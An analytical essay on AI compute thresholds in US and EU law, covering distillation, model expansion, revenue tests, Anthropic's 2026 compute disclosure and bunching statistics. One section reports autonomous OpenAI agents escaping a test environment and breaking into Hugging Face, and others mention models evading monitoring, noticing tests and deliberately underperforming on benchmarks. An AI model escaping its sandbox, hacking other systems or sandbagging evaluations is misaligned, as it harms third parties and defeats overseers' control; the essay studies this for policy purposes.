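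Another approach is to make the original developer responsible. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers requiring original developers to block fine-tuning that exceeds a set amount of compute or would weaken a model's safeguards, and to withdraw access from customers who do it anyway. That could work when customers use the model through the developer's servers, but not for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw access once people have downloaded them.

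### Reusing another model

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model's examples of good answers, so it doesn't have to learn everything from raw text. Pistillo and Villalobos group this with two methods from reinforcement learning. Kickstarting uses trained agents to guide a new one, and reincarnation uses an earlier agent's training to speed up its successor's. A kickstarted student can overtake its teacher. In one experiment, it matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, and its final performance was 42% higher.

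The compute saved by distillation varies widely. In one set of tests that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Orca, a small model distilled from ChatGPT and GPT-4, used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. MiniMA, another small model, used a fiftieth of the compute of the Llama model it was distilled from.

They estimate a saving of up to about ten times and assume that the student is as capable as the teacher. Only the 60% figure clearly compares distilled models with others of equal performance, and all of these models are small by current standards. Ten times is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical saving.

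Neither the executive order nor the AI Act addressed reuse. The European Commission has since decided that a student model's total does not include the compute used to train its teacher. The total does include the compute used to generate the student's training data, including any discarded samples, if that data is not public. Generating the data takes much less compute than training the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that efficiently running a model trained on 10^24 FLOP takes about 10^11 FLOP, and this figure grows with the square root of training compute. If that figure is for each token, a teacher trained on 10^26 FLOP would use about 10^12 FLOP per token. Generating a trillion tokens of training data would then take 10^24 FLOP, about 1% of the compute used to train the teacher.

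A company could try to avoid a threshold by training a large model and selling only a smaller model distilled from it. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned describes how this might work in Europe, where the Act covers models placed on the market. He doubts that it would succeed, because the Act also lets regulators classify a model by its abilities. Another reason for doubt is that, under the guidelines, a model can count as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product. The approach does not work in California, where unreleased models also count.

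Distilling another company's model is a more serious gap. A builder that trains a model on outputs bought from a rival has not trained the rival's model, so in California the compute used to train the rival's model doesn't count towards the builder's total.

New York's original distillation clause applied to developers that spent at least $5 million extracting a frontier model's capabilities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that, to count as large, a developer also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. By that account, a small builder would have escaped the full duties even if lawmakers had kept the clause.

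Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that lawmakers could cover every student model whose teacher model was above the threshold, which is roughly what New York tried. Alternatively, lawmakers could divide the threshold by the factor by which reuse cuts compute, giving 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in Europe for models made this way. With the 2.5-times saving, the American threshold would be 4 × 10^25. In December 2024 fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP, so they thought regulators could cope. But they noted that a team of six made Orca, and that the number of developers using these methods could grow quickly. Covering students of large teachers is also hard in practice because a builder often cannot know how much compute its teacher took.

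### Expanding a model

In model expansion, a developer copies the parameters of a small trained model into a larger one, adds new parameters, and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch because part of it already works. Experiments collected by Pistillo and Villalobos show training savings of 20% to 76%. The highest figure comes from an image model, and the same method saved 39% and 60% on two language models. All of these models are far smaller than frontier models.

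A developer could expand an existing model so that the original training and the later growth each stay below the threshold, although together they exceed it. Current law mostly prevents this. SB 53 counts the compute used for "other material modifications", and the European Commission counts the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model, including weights merged from several models.

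A developer that expands a smaller model into a larger one could also keep total training compute below the threshold and still match a model that would have crossed it if trained from scratch. No current threshold adjusts for this. Pistillo and Villalobos propose lower thresholds for expanded models, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in Europe, or 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 if lawmakers want to allow for the largest compute savings.

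Expansion is one of many ways to train more efficiently. If a legislature lowered the threshold for each one, it would be writing specific training methods into the statute, and I find it hard to see where that would end.

### Spending compute at the time of use

A developer can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each request, for example by having the model reason at greater length or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, making ten times as many attempts on one mathematics benchmark helped as much as using five times the training compute. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of compute per request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, this method can replace even more training compute, although each further gain requires more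 compute per request.

Harned describes a way to use the gaps that needs no new training. Researchers linked six openly available models so that each could use the others' answers, and together they beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow instructions. None of the six had crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

No compute threshold in force counts the computation used to run a model. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert any computation beyond what the model needs to run efficiently into its training equivalent and add it to the training total. Suppose a model was trained on 10^24 FLOP and needs about 10^11 FLOP to run efficiently. If its developer uses 10^14 instead, the extra factor of 1,000 is equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Under their proposal, the law would treat the model as if it had been trained on 10^26 FLOP, well over the European threshold.

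They concede that this kind of evasion may not be worthwhile, because it makes every answer far more expensive. That expense matters much less to someone who wants a single answer to a dangerous question than to a company with millions of users. The user can also decide how much compute to use after the developer has released the model, and the developer of an open-weight model would never find out, so a rule about training is a poor way to control that use.

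### The revenue threshold

The state laws leave another gap that developers can use without technical skill. A developer with $500 million or less in yearly revenue has only the lighter duties, however large its model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators raised this revenue limit from $100 million in response to the bill's opponents. They also removed coverage of some models below the compute threshold that an earlier version had included.

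Revenue is a weak guide to what a company can build. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, which investors could give to a firm that has no revenue. The law counts affiliates' revenue only if they control the developer, are under its control or share an owner with it, so a wealthy minority investor's revenue doesn't count. Since the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company that earned $450 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

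Hardly any company would turn away customers to keep its revenue under $500 million, so this threshold is unlikely to cause much arbitrage. It also weakens the argument from compliance costs, because a small American firm that is already exempt from the expensive duties has almost nothing to gain by staying below 10^26 FLOP. Under state law, the developers that still have a reason to do so are mainly mid-tier ones that belong to large corporate groups or have large sales of their own.

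California's legislature knew its law left a gap, because its own findings allowed that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risk. The Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but its instructions are to keep "frontier developer" for companies at the frontier and "large frontier developer" for well-resourced ones. A small company with a dangerous model some way behind the frontier fits neither description. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

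### Cheapness as the simpler explanation

Every technique that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, apart from heavy computation at the time of use, saves money whether or not a law exists. A builder that adds 10^24 FLOP to an open-weight model spends about $0.7 million on compute and avoids spending $35 million on the original run. That saving is about 40 times the highest estimate of first-year compliance costs in New York, so the builder would make the same choice if there were no thresholds.

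Researchers described distillation in 2015 and kickstarting in 2018, years before the first compute threshold in October 2023. So when a small firm distils a model today, that is almost no evidence that it wants to avoid regulation.

Better evidence of arbitrage would be a choice that makes sense only because of the law. For example, a builder might plan to add 2 × 10^25 FLOP to the open-weight model in the table but stop at 1.6 × 10^25, just under a third of the model's original training compute. It might distil when training from scratch would have been cheaper, or change its plans soon after a law passed. The European Commission noted in 2025 that few modifications were likely to reach a third of the original compute, so few builders would have had reason to stop short of it.

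The most plausible candidate for real arbitrage is a mid-tier developer that sells in Europe. A firm with a turnover of €50 million that planned a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it to 9.5 × 10^24. By the same scaling law, its model's error would be about 3.6% higher. The firm would save about $1.8 million in compute and avoid the systemic-risk duties, along with the risk of a €15 million fine for breaching them. The Commission could still designate the model, but only if its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, which is seldom true of mid-tier models.

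Because of that same fact, the firm could instead lawfully train the larger model and contest its systemic-risk classification. It would have to support its case with benchmark results or forecasts, and the duties would apply while the Commission considered the case. A company with few staff and a release date to meet might still find the smaller run easier.

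## The case that powerful models fall below the threshold without anyone evading it

A small firm that distils another company's model saves far more on compute than it could save on compliance. The largest developers also want to train cheaply, so a company that finds a more efficient method will use it whether or not a law sets a threshold at 10^26 FLOP. On this view, some powerful models fall outside the law because of ordinary engineering, and rules against avoidance would not bring them under it.

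Dean Ball made this case in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, 2024) by comparing compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, an American law that regulates banks differently depending on how much capital they hold. A bank has some reason to stay under such a threshold, but most companies want to grow, which limits how far they will go to avoid crossing it. Compute is an expense that companies already want to reduce, so a compute threshold gives developers one more reason to use less of it.

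Ball expected developers at both ends of the industry to use compute more efficiently. Startups, universities and Chinese companies cut off from chips by American export controls have to economise, and at OpenAI or Google even a tiny improvement can save millions of dollars. His examples included Sophia, a training method said to cut compute use by as much as 10%, and a technique from the Japanese company Sakana AI that merges existing open models into a better one with very little extra compute. He also cited a model from Cohere, which makes language models for businesses. A year after GPT-4's release, Cohere's model outperformed the original version with about one eighteenth as many parameters.

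Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (July 2024) attributes much of the recent progress to cleaner training data, improvements after pre-training, and better model designs rather than to compute. On a public leaderboard, models with fewer than 13 billion parameters consistently matched or beat larger ones. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. Cohere predicted that more and more models well below the thresholds would outperform models above them while facing less oversight.

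As a developer of such models, Cohere had an interest in the argument, and its evidence was weaker than it looked. Like Ball's example, it compared numbers of parameters, which the law doesn't count. A rough formula for the compute in a pre-training run is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

because each token takes about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the model and four on the way back. Suppose one model has 8 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, while another has 180 billion and trains on 3.5 trillion. The second has 22 times as many parameters but uses only about five times as much compute (3.8 × 10^24 FLOP against 7.2 × 10^23). Both are also far below 10^25. Cohere itself noted that few existing models were known to reach the legal thresholds, so in 2024 the claim that strong models would slip under them was still a forecast.

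The critique had some effect in California. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), Governor Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it covered all large models, whatever their risk, rather than high-risk models of every size. The experts he then consulted agreed that regulators should also consider risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint", meaning its effects once people use it. SB 53 nevertheless kept the 10^26 threshold and added only the revenue test.

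### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

The estimate that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months gives a rough idea of the speed. If a certain level of ability took 10^26 FLOP when the threshold first appeared in October 2023, then after t months it would take

10^26 × 2^(−t/9)

That comes to 10^25 FLOP after 30 months, in April 2026, and about 6 × 10^24 by December 2026, which is below even the European threshold. Anthropic began asking for a tenfold lower American threshold in June 2026, two months after the tenfold drop in this estimate. The nine-month halving time is an estimate for language models in general. If halving took 12 months, the tenfold drop would not come until early 2027.

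Ball pointed out that a fixed threshold also covers more companies each year, because cheaper chips let more of them afford a training run above it. He feared that a threshold left at 10^26 would eventually put much of the industry under government oversight. Raising it would leave only the largest companies covered, and he thought they already took safety seriously. He wanted to stop using compute to trigger regulation of models, although he accepted that it could still trigger reporting. SB 53 is mostly a reporting law, so his objection applies to it less than to the more demanding bills of 2024.

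None of this shows that the leading developers' models would fall below the threshold. Suppose a company plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then finds a method four times as efficient. It could train the planned model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or use the full 2 × 10^26 to train a model that would previously have taken 8 × 10^26. A company racing for the lead would plausibly choose the better model, and its compute total would then stay the same. Whether the third view holds at the frontier depends on which option the leading developers have chosen, and they rarely publish their compute totals.

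### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's policies on scaling safely, disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家 reports that some took considerably less, and that he thinks people outside the company generally overestimate how much compute it uses.

McCandlish concluded that compute is a poorer guide to progress at the frontier than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He also concluded that progress could speed up without much larger training runs as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms. He still considers compute essential to AI development, but he wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single training run.

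The statement is the best evidence for the third view because it comes from a company whose models are among the strongest available, but it is thin. McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, did not explain how Anthropic counts compute, and offered no independent check. "Most" could still mean that one or more models are above the threshold, and one such model is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer that must publish a safety framework.

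Whether a model near the threshold falls below it could depend on how compute is counted. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on generating synthetic training data.

| What the developer counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning, both named in California's definition | 9 × 10^25 | No |
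| Those two plus synthetic data, as the EU counts | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

The choice of counting method would matter much less for a model at 2 × 10^25 by the narrowest count. McCandlish's remark that some models were well below the threshold suggests that a few were in that position.

Anthropic also benefits from a low total, which exempts a model from some duties and makes the company look efficient next to its rivals. But it had already asked for a lower threshold, and McCandlish acknowledged that the disclosure would hurt it somewhat against competitors. I therefore find the general claim, that at least some frontier models now take less than 10^26 FLOP, more credible than any precise reading of "most".

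### Judging a model by how it was trained

Jared Kaplan published his figures the same day, in reply to Jakub Pachocki's proposal to limit pre-training loss as a guard against AI systems improving themselves without supervision. Kaplan pointed out that such a limit would have restricted GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

Loss measures the resulting base model rather than what went into it, so it may rank models better than compute does when their later training is similar. For example, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher on Anthropic's index. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, largely because of reinforcement learning. Loss is therefore useful for comparing two models only if the developer trained them in much the same way after pretraining, a condition that Heim and Koessler also attached to compute.

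Kaplan's figures don't include compute, so they aren't enough to establish that a total compute count would also rank GPT-4.5 above o3. Unlike a loss figure, a count that includes reinforcement learning would at least reflect the training that made o3 better. But if an operation of reinforcement learning raises capability more than an operation of pre-training, two models with equal totals could still differ greatly in what they can do.

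Capability is also an imperfect guide to harm. Anthropic's recent system cards give each model an automated misalignment score, with higher scores meaning more bad behaviour. According to IT之家, the score fell as the pre-trained models got bigger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. On that measure, a size threshold would single out the better-behaved models. Kaplan warned against taking the trend at face value, because newer models are also more likely to notice that they are being tested.

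He proposed several measures together instead of a single limit on loss, including capability benchmarks run after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a developer uses a new frontier model internally to build its successor. Cohere had made a similar suggestion in 2024, that models in the top percentiles of regularly updated benchmarks should get extra scrutiny. Such a threshold would rise as frontier models improve and would cover an efficiently trained model. But a developer could deliberately do worse on the benchmark, a weakness Heim and Koessler identified.

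### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. In September, Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute behind AI models, concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published either total.

The economics of reinforcement learning make it plausible that powerful models will fall below the threshold without anyone evading it. A developer might use 10^26 FLOP to pre-train a model and another 10^24, or 1%, for reinforcement learning. Doing ten times as much reinforcement learning would add 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $6 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Ten times as much pre-training would add 9 × 10^26 FLOP, or about $630 million, and would take far longer on the same chips. A developer in a hurry would spend its next few million dollars on reinforcement learning,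 and could do that with a smaller base model that is cheaper to run.

The saving is temporary. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase takes as much compute as a tenfold increase in pre-training would, and totals start to rise again. Newer models may therefore use less compute than their predecessors only while a method is new.

GPT-5 is also a fairly clear example of a drop in compute that the law did not cause, since no American law imposed duties at the 10^26 threshold when it was released. The comparison with GPT-4.5 doesn't establish that GPT-5 was below the threshold, because GPT-4.5 may have been far enough above it that a smaller successor would exceed it too.

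### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. California's SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the US, was in force, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

"Reporting threshold" could mean either the law's definition of a "critical safety incident", the only kind developers must report, or its requirement that the incident involve a frontier model, which brings in the 10^26 compute threshold. McCandlish blamed the compute threshold, saying that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the law.

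The definition of an incident seems to have been enough by itself to exclude the break-in. According to National Law Review's summary, an event counts if death or injury results from someone gaining access to a model's weights or from the developer losing control of the model. It also counts if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but there were no reported deaths or injuries, and nothing reported about the break-in approaches the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that make a risk catastrophic. An OpenAI model trained on 10^27 FLOP could have done the same thing without meeting any of these tests.

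The last kind of incident is harder to dismiss. It covers a frontier model that deceives its own developer to get around safety controls, and it requires no injury. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* omits it, saying that the law requires reports only in cases of physical harm. Agents that escape a test environment have certainly got around a control, but they may not have deceived anyone. If they did, whether OpenAI had to report the incident would depend on the model's size.

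So the compute threshold may have been a second obstacle, but the only evidence for it is McCandlish's remark. He works for a competitor, and he said in the same statement that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training figures. OpenAI's response doesn't settle the question either. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company asking for the law to cover "frontier models under training or evaluation" that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI may regard its agents as frontier models in the legal sense, or it may only be using the everyday phrase.

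### What the state proposed to change

California's government has mostly treated the definition as the problem. In September, Newsom issued an order asking state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies responded in November with a report titled *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

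Its recommendations, as listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, include reporting more kinds of incident and cutting the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, but not lowering the compute threshold. The following table shows why that omission could matter in a future case like the Hugging Face one, in which a model breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer.

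| | Today's definition of an incident | A definition that includes break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 FLOP | No report | Report only if the model took more than 10^26 |
| Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | No report | Report if the model took more than 10^25 |

Lowering the threshold alone would have changed nothing in the July case, which counts against McCandlish's explanation of it. Widening the definition alone would fix the problem for the largest models, but if most new models from Anthropic and other companies take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, it would cover few of the models that can carry out such an attack.

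The summaries differ on which companies the other recommendations would cover. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", with independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing Anadolu Agency, describes standards for major developers of advanced models. If "all AI companies" is meant literally, the new duties would apply to models of any size. If legislators instead define "major" using the existing definition of a large frontier developer, a company that has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would remain exempt. The report has no legal force until the legislature acts on it.

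One of the report's recommendations does respond to the change in how companies make progress. It would have developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. That compute goes into experiments and research, so no single model's total includes it, and McCandlish expects much of the future progress to come from it.

The break-in had legal consequences even without an SB 53 report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents the same week the recommendations appeared. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, while timely reports, according to SB 53's findings in AGORA's copy, let the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. A model able to break into another company seems to have such capabilities.

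### Whether an innocent gap stays innocent

A developer can fall below a threshold by accident once and then choose to stay there. Suppose a company trains a model on 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 without any thought of the law. In 2027 it has more chips and plans a run of 1.3 × 10^26. Its lawyers point out that this would be its first frontier model and would require it to publish a safety framework, so it settles for 9.5 × 10^25 and uses the remaining compute for experiments. Only the 2027 model is arbitrage, but an outsider would just see two strong models from a company that has always trained efficiently.

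Cohere warned in 2024 that developers might limit their compute and rely on other improvements to stay below a threshold. Its second example came from Executive Order 14110, which set a much lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A developer could avoid that lower threshold by limiting the share of biological data. Cohere also credits the improvements in its first example with ordinary progress, so it is hard to tell from a finished model's compute total whether its developer was trying to avoid the threshold.

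McCandlish's disclosure makes deliberate evasion more likely, because every developer has now learned from a credible source that a model below 10^26 FLOP can be at the frontier. It also makes the gap easier for lawmakers to close, but OpenAI's proposed amendment might not close it. If "frontier model" keeps its present legal meaning, the amendment would not cover a break-in by a model trained on 9 × 10^25 FLOP, though nothing in the quoted text suggests that OpenAI intends this.

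If a company shrank a planned training run after a law passed, that would reveal an intent to avoid the threshold, but companies keep such plans secret. Regulators could get some evidence from compute totals over several generations of models. If a company kept adding chips and revenue while its largest run stayed just under 10^26 operations, regulators would have reason to ask why, although better returns from reinforcement learning could produce the same pattern.

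Legislators can also keep a gap open knowingly. ITPro noted when SB 53 became law that its reporting rules were weaker than those in the previous year's bill. The state's regular process for updating the definitions has been slow to reflect new facts. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* set 1 June 2026 as the deadline for public comments on its first set of recommendations, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face and six months before McCandlish's statement. Legislators could propose new bills from 7 December, three days after that statement.

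## Whether training runs cluster just below the thresholds

Outsiders can rarely tell when a single company shrinks a training run to avoid a law. If several companies did it, though, too many finished models would fall just below the threshold and too few just above it, compared with the smooth spread expected without the law. Economists call this pattern bunching and use it to study how people and firms respond to taxes and regulations.

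To measure bunching, an economist sorts the cases by size, fits a smooth curve to those well away from the threshold, and extends the curve across it to predict how many cases should lie on each side. Suppose the curve predicts 10 models between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and another 10 between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26, but the actual counts are 14 and 6. This suggests that developers kept four models below the threshold, or about 40% of those they would otherwise have trained just above it.

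If the counts were 10 and 6, four models would be missing above the threshold with no matching increase below it. Their developers may have cancelled them or kept them private. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) mentions this possibility, since regulation could make companies less willing to release the models it covers.

Most of the runs that companies shrink to get below a threshold should be ones planned only slightly above it. By the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos used, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP raises a model's error by about 1.4%, while cutting it from 2 × 10^26 raises the error by 11%. Ideally, a test would compare the number of runs in narrow bands, perhaps 10% on either side of the threshold. But so few companies train models this large that those bands would usually be empty, and the narrowest useful band is about a factor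 of two.

### French firms and export chips

The best-known example of bunching comes from France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that, between 1995 and 2007, fewer than half as many French firms had 50 employees as had 49. The paper estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would, and that they cost the country 3.4% of GDP in its main case, in which wages adjust only partly. Other economists have since argued that part of the cluster comes from firms under-reporting their headcount rather than limiting their size.

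France has thousands of firms near its threshold, and official records count their employees. Researchers studying AI models have neither so many cases nor such exact records. The French estimate still gives a sense of scale. A cost equal to a few per cent of the wage bill was enough to produce an obvious cluster, whereas the highest estimate of first-year compliance costs in New York is about 0.001% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. Publishing and reporting duties alone should therefore cause little bunching among leading developers.

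AI chips provide a more direct example of a company designing a product around a threshold. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China, partly based on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. In November 2022 Reuters reported that Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a new chip, the A800, which transferred 400 gigabytes a second. The A100 that it replaced transferred 600, the lowest speed the rule covered. The H800 followed in 2023, with about half the transfer rate of Nvidia's flagship H100, according to Reuters. In October 2023 the government dropped the transfer-rate test and set new limits that covered both chips.

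This was recognisable as arbitrage without statistics because Nvidia changed the one specification that the rule measured, did so within weeks, and said publicly that the A800 met the government's test. The chips remained very useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. An AI developer that stayed below a compute threshold would leave much less evidence, because it doesn't have to publish a specification sheet for its training runs.

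### Estimated compute for sixteen models

Researchers testing for bunching depend mostly on Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI lists 33 models released up to mid-2025 that it believes were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. When a developer publishes enough detail, Epoch AI calculates compute from the number of parameters and training tokens, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Otherwise it usually infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute. It takes the median of these estimates.

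The release dates and uncertainty ranges in the table below come mainly from Epoch AI's database, *Compute-intensive models*, and the Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI's summary of its research. The figures for DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b are based on numbers their developers published, and the GPT-6 Astra figure on a news report. Every threshold in the last column triggered legal duties in at least one jurisdiction on the model's release date.

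| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis and uncertainty | 10^25 | 10^26 | Thresholds in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and training time; 90% range 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 | Above | Below | None |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Developer's announcement | At the line | Below | US 10^26 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmarks and guesses about hardware; low precision | Above | Below | US 10^26 |
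| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Benchmarks; low precision | Above | Below | US 10^26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Developer's paper; high precision | Above | Below | US 10^26 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | Known compute, which Epoch AI uses to check its method | Below | Below | US 10^26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens; pre-training only | Below | Below | US 10^26 |
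| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, training time and xAI's statements; high precision | Above | Above | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Training cost; range 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | Above | Below | None |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmarks; low precision | Above | Unclear | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Speculative | Above | Below | None |
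| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Above | Unclear | None |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate | Above | Above | None |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens; pre-training only | Below | Below | None |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | At most 7.5 × 10^24 | Developer's chip-hours at full 16-bit speed | Below | Below | EU 10^25 |
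| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 3 to 4 × 10^26 | Reported chips and training time | Above | Above | EU 10^25, California 10^26 |

Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b are all open-weight models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Avoiding the American threshold of 10^26 can't explain the totals for the three most recent, because a developer trying to stay under 10^26 has no reason to stop at 3 × 10^24. Those totals are also too small to fit an attempt to get as close as possible to the European threshold of 10^25, except perhaps for gpt-oss-120b, which took at most 7.5 × 10^24.

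GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's flagship model at release. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the company trained it on 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days, but gives no FLOP total. At the H100's full speed of 989 trillion operations a second, that many chips would perform 7.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Real training runs are slower, but Nvidia reached about 41% of full speed with its Nemotron-4 340B model. At that rate, 90 to 120 days of training would take between 3 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and newer chips would raise the total. If the report is right, Astra could be below the American threshold only if the chips averaged less than 13% of their full speed.

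xAI must have started training Grok 3 while Executive Order 14110 still applied, despite the suspicious timing of the model's release. No model in the table exceeded 10^26 FLOP while the order was in force, and Grok 3 came out 28 days after President Trump revoked it. But 100,000 H100s would need 54 days at full speed to perform Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The order covered training as well as finished models, so releasing Grok 3 after the revocation didn't keep the run outside it.

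### Working out the odds

Suppose that 12 models fall within a factor of two of a threshold, and that without a law each would be equally likely to land on either side. The number of ways to have 9, 10, 11 or 12 of them below the threshold is

220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 299

out of 2^12 = 4,096 equally likely arrangements. So 9 or more would land below by chance about 7.3% of the time. Most researchers would call that suggestive but not conclusive. Ten or more below would happen by chance only 1.9% of the time.

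The calculation depends on the even split, which is hard to justify because no one knows the natural distribution of training compute. Kumar and Manning did not fit a standard statistical curve to it because they couldn't tell whether any was a good match. They did find a regular pattern in the models from 2017 to 2023, in which models ten times as large received 8 to 12.6 times as much compute in total. Since each larger model takes ten times as much compute, there must be 0.8 to 1.26 times as many of them. Over bands a factor of two wide, this puts the natural share below a threshold at 48% to 52%, so an even split looks reasonable. The chance of finding 9 or more of 12 below the threshold is then 6% to 9%.

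That pattern does not hold near the size of the largest training run at the time, because no models exist beyond it. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok 3 was the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. So before February 2025, every known model near that threshold was below it, and would have been with or without the executive order. Without any avoidance, the share of nearby models below a threshold falls towards half only once several companies have trained well beyond it. If that share were still 60%, 9 or more of 12 models would fall below the threshold by chance 23% of the time.

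The test can also miss real avoidance. Suppose a quarter of the developers that would have trained just above the threshold cut their runs to stay below it. Each of the 12 models then has a 62.5% chance of being below, and the count reaches the 9 needed to detect avoidance only 28% of the time. With 100 models near the threshold, a test with the same false-alarm rate would detect this much avoidance about 85% of the time.

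The real numbers are much smaller than 100. Epoch AI's estimates put five models within a factor of two of 10^26:

- Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5.0 × 10^25
- Claude Sonnet 4, at 5.0 × 10^25
- Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2 × 10^25, a preliminary figure from when Meta was still training it
- GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25
- Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26

Four of the five models are below the threshold. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, at least four would be below it 19% of the time. Of the four, only Gemini 1.0 Ultra came out while any American law set a threshold at 10^26. It was also the largest model in Epoch AI's data at the time, so there were no models above the threshold to compare it with.

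### A cluster on the wrong side of the European threshold

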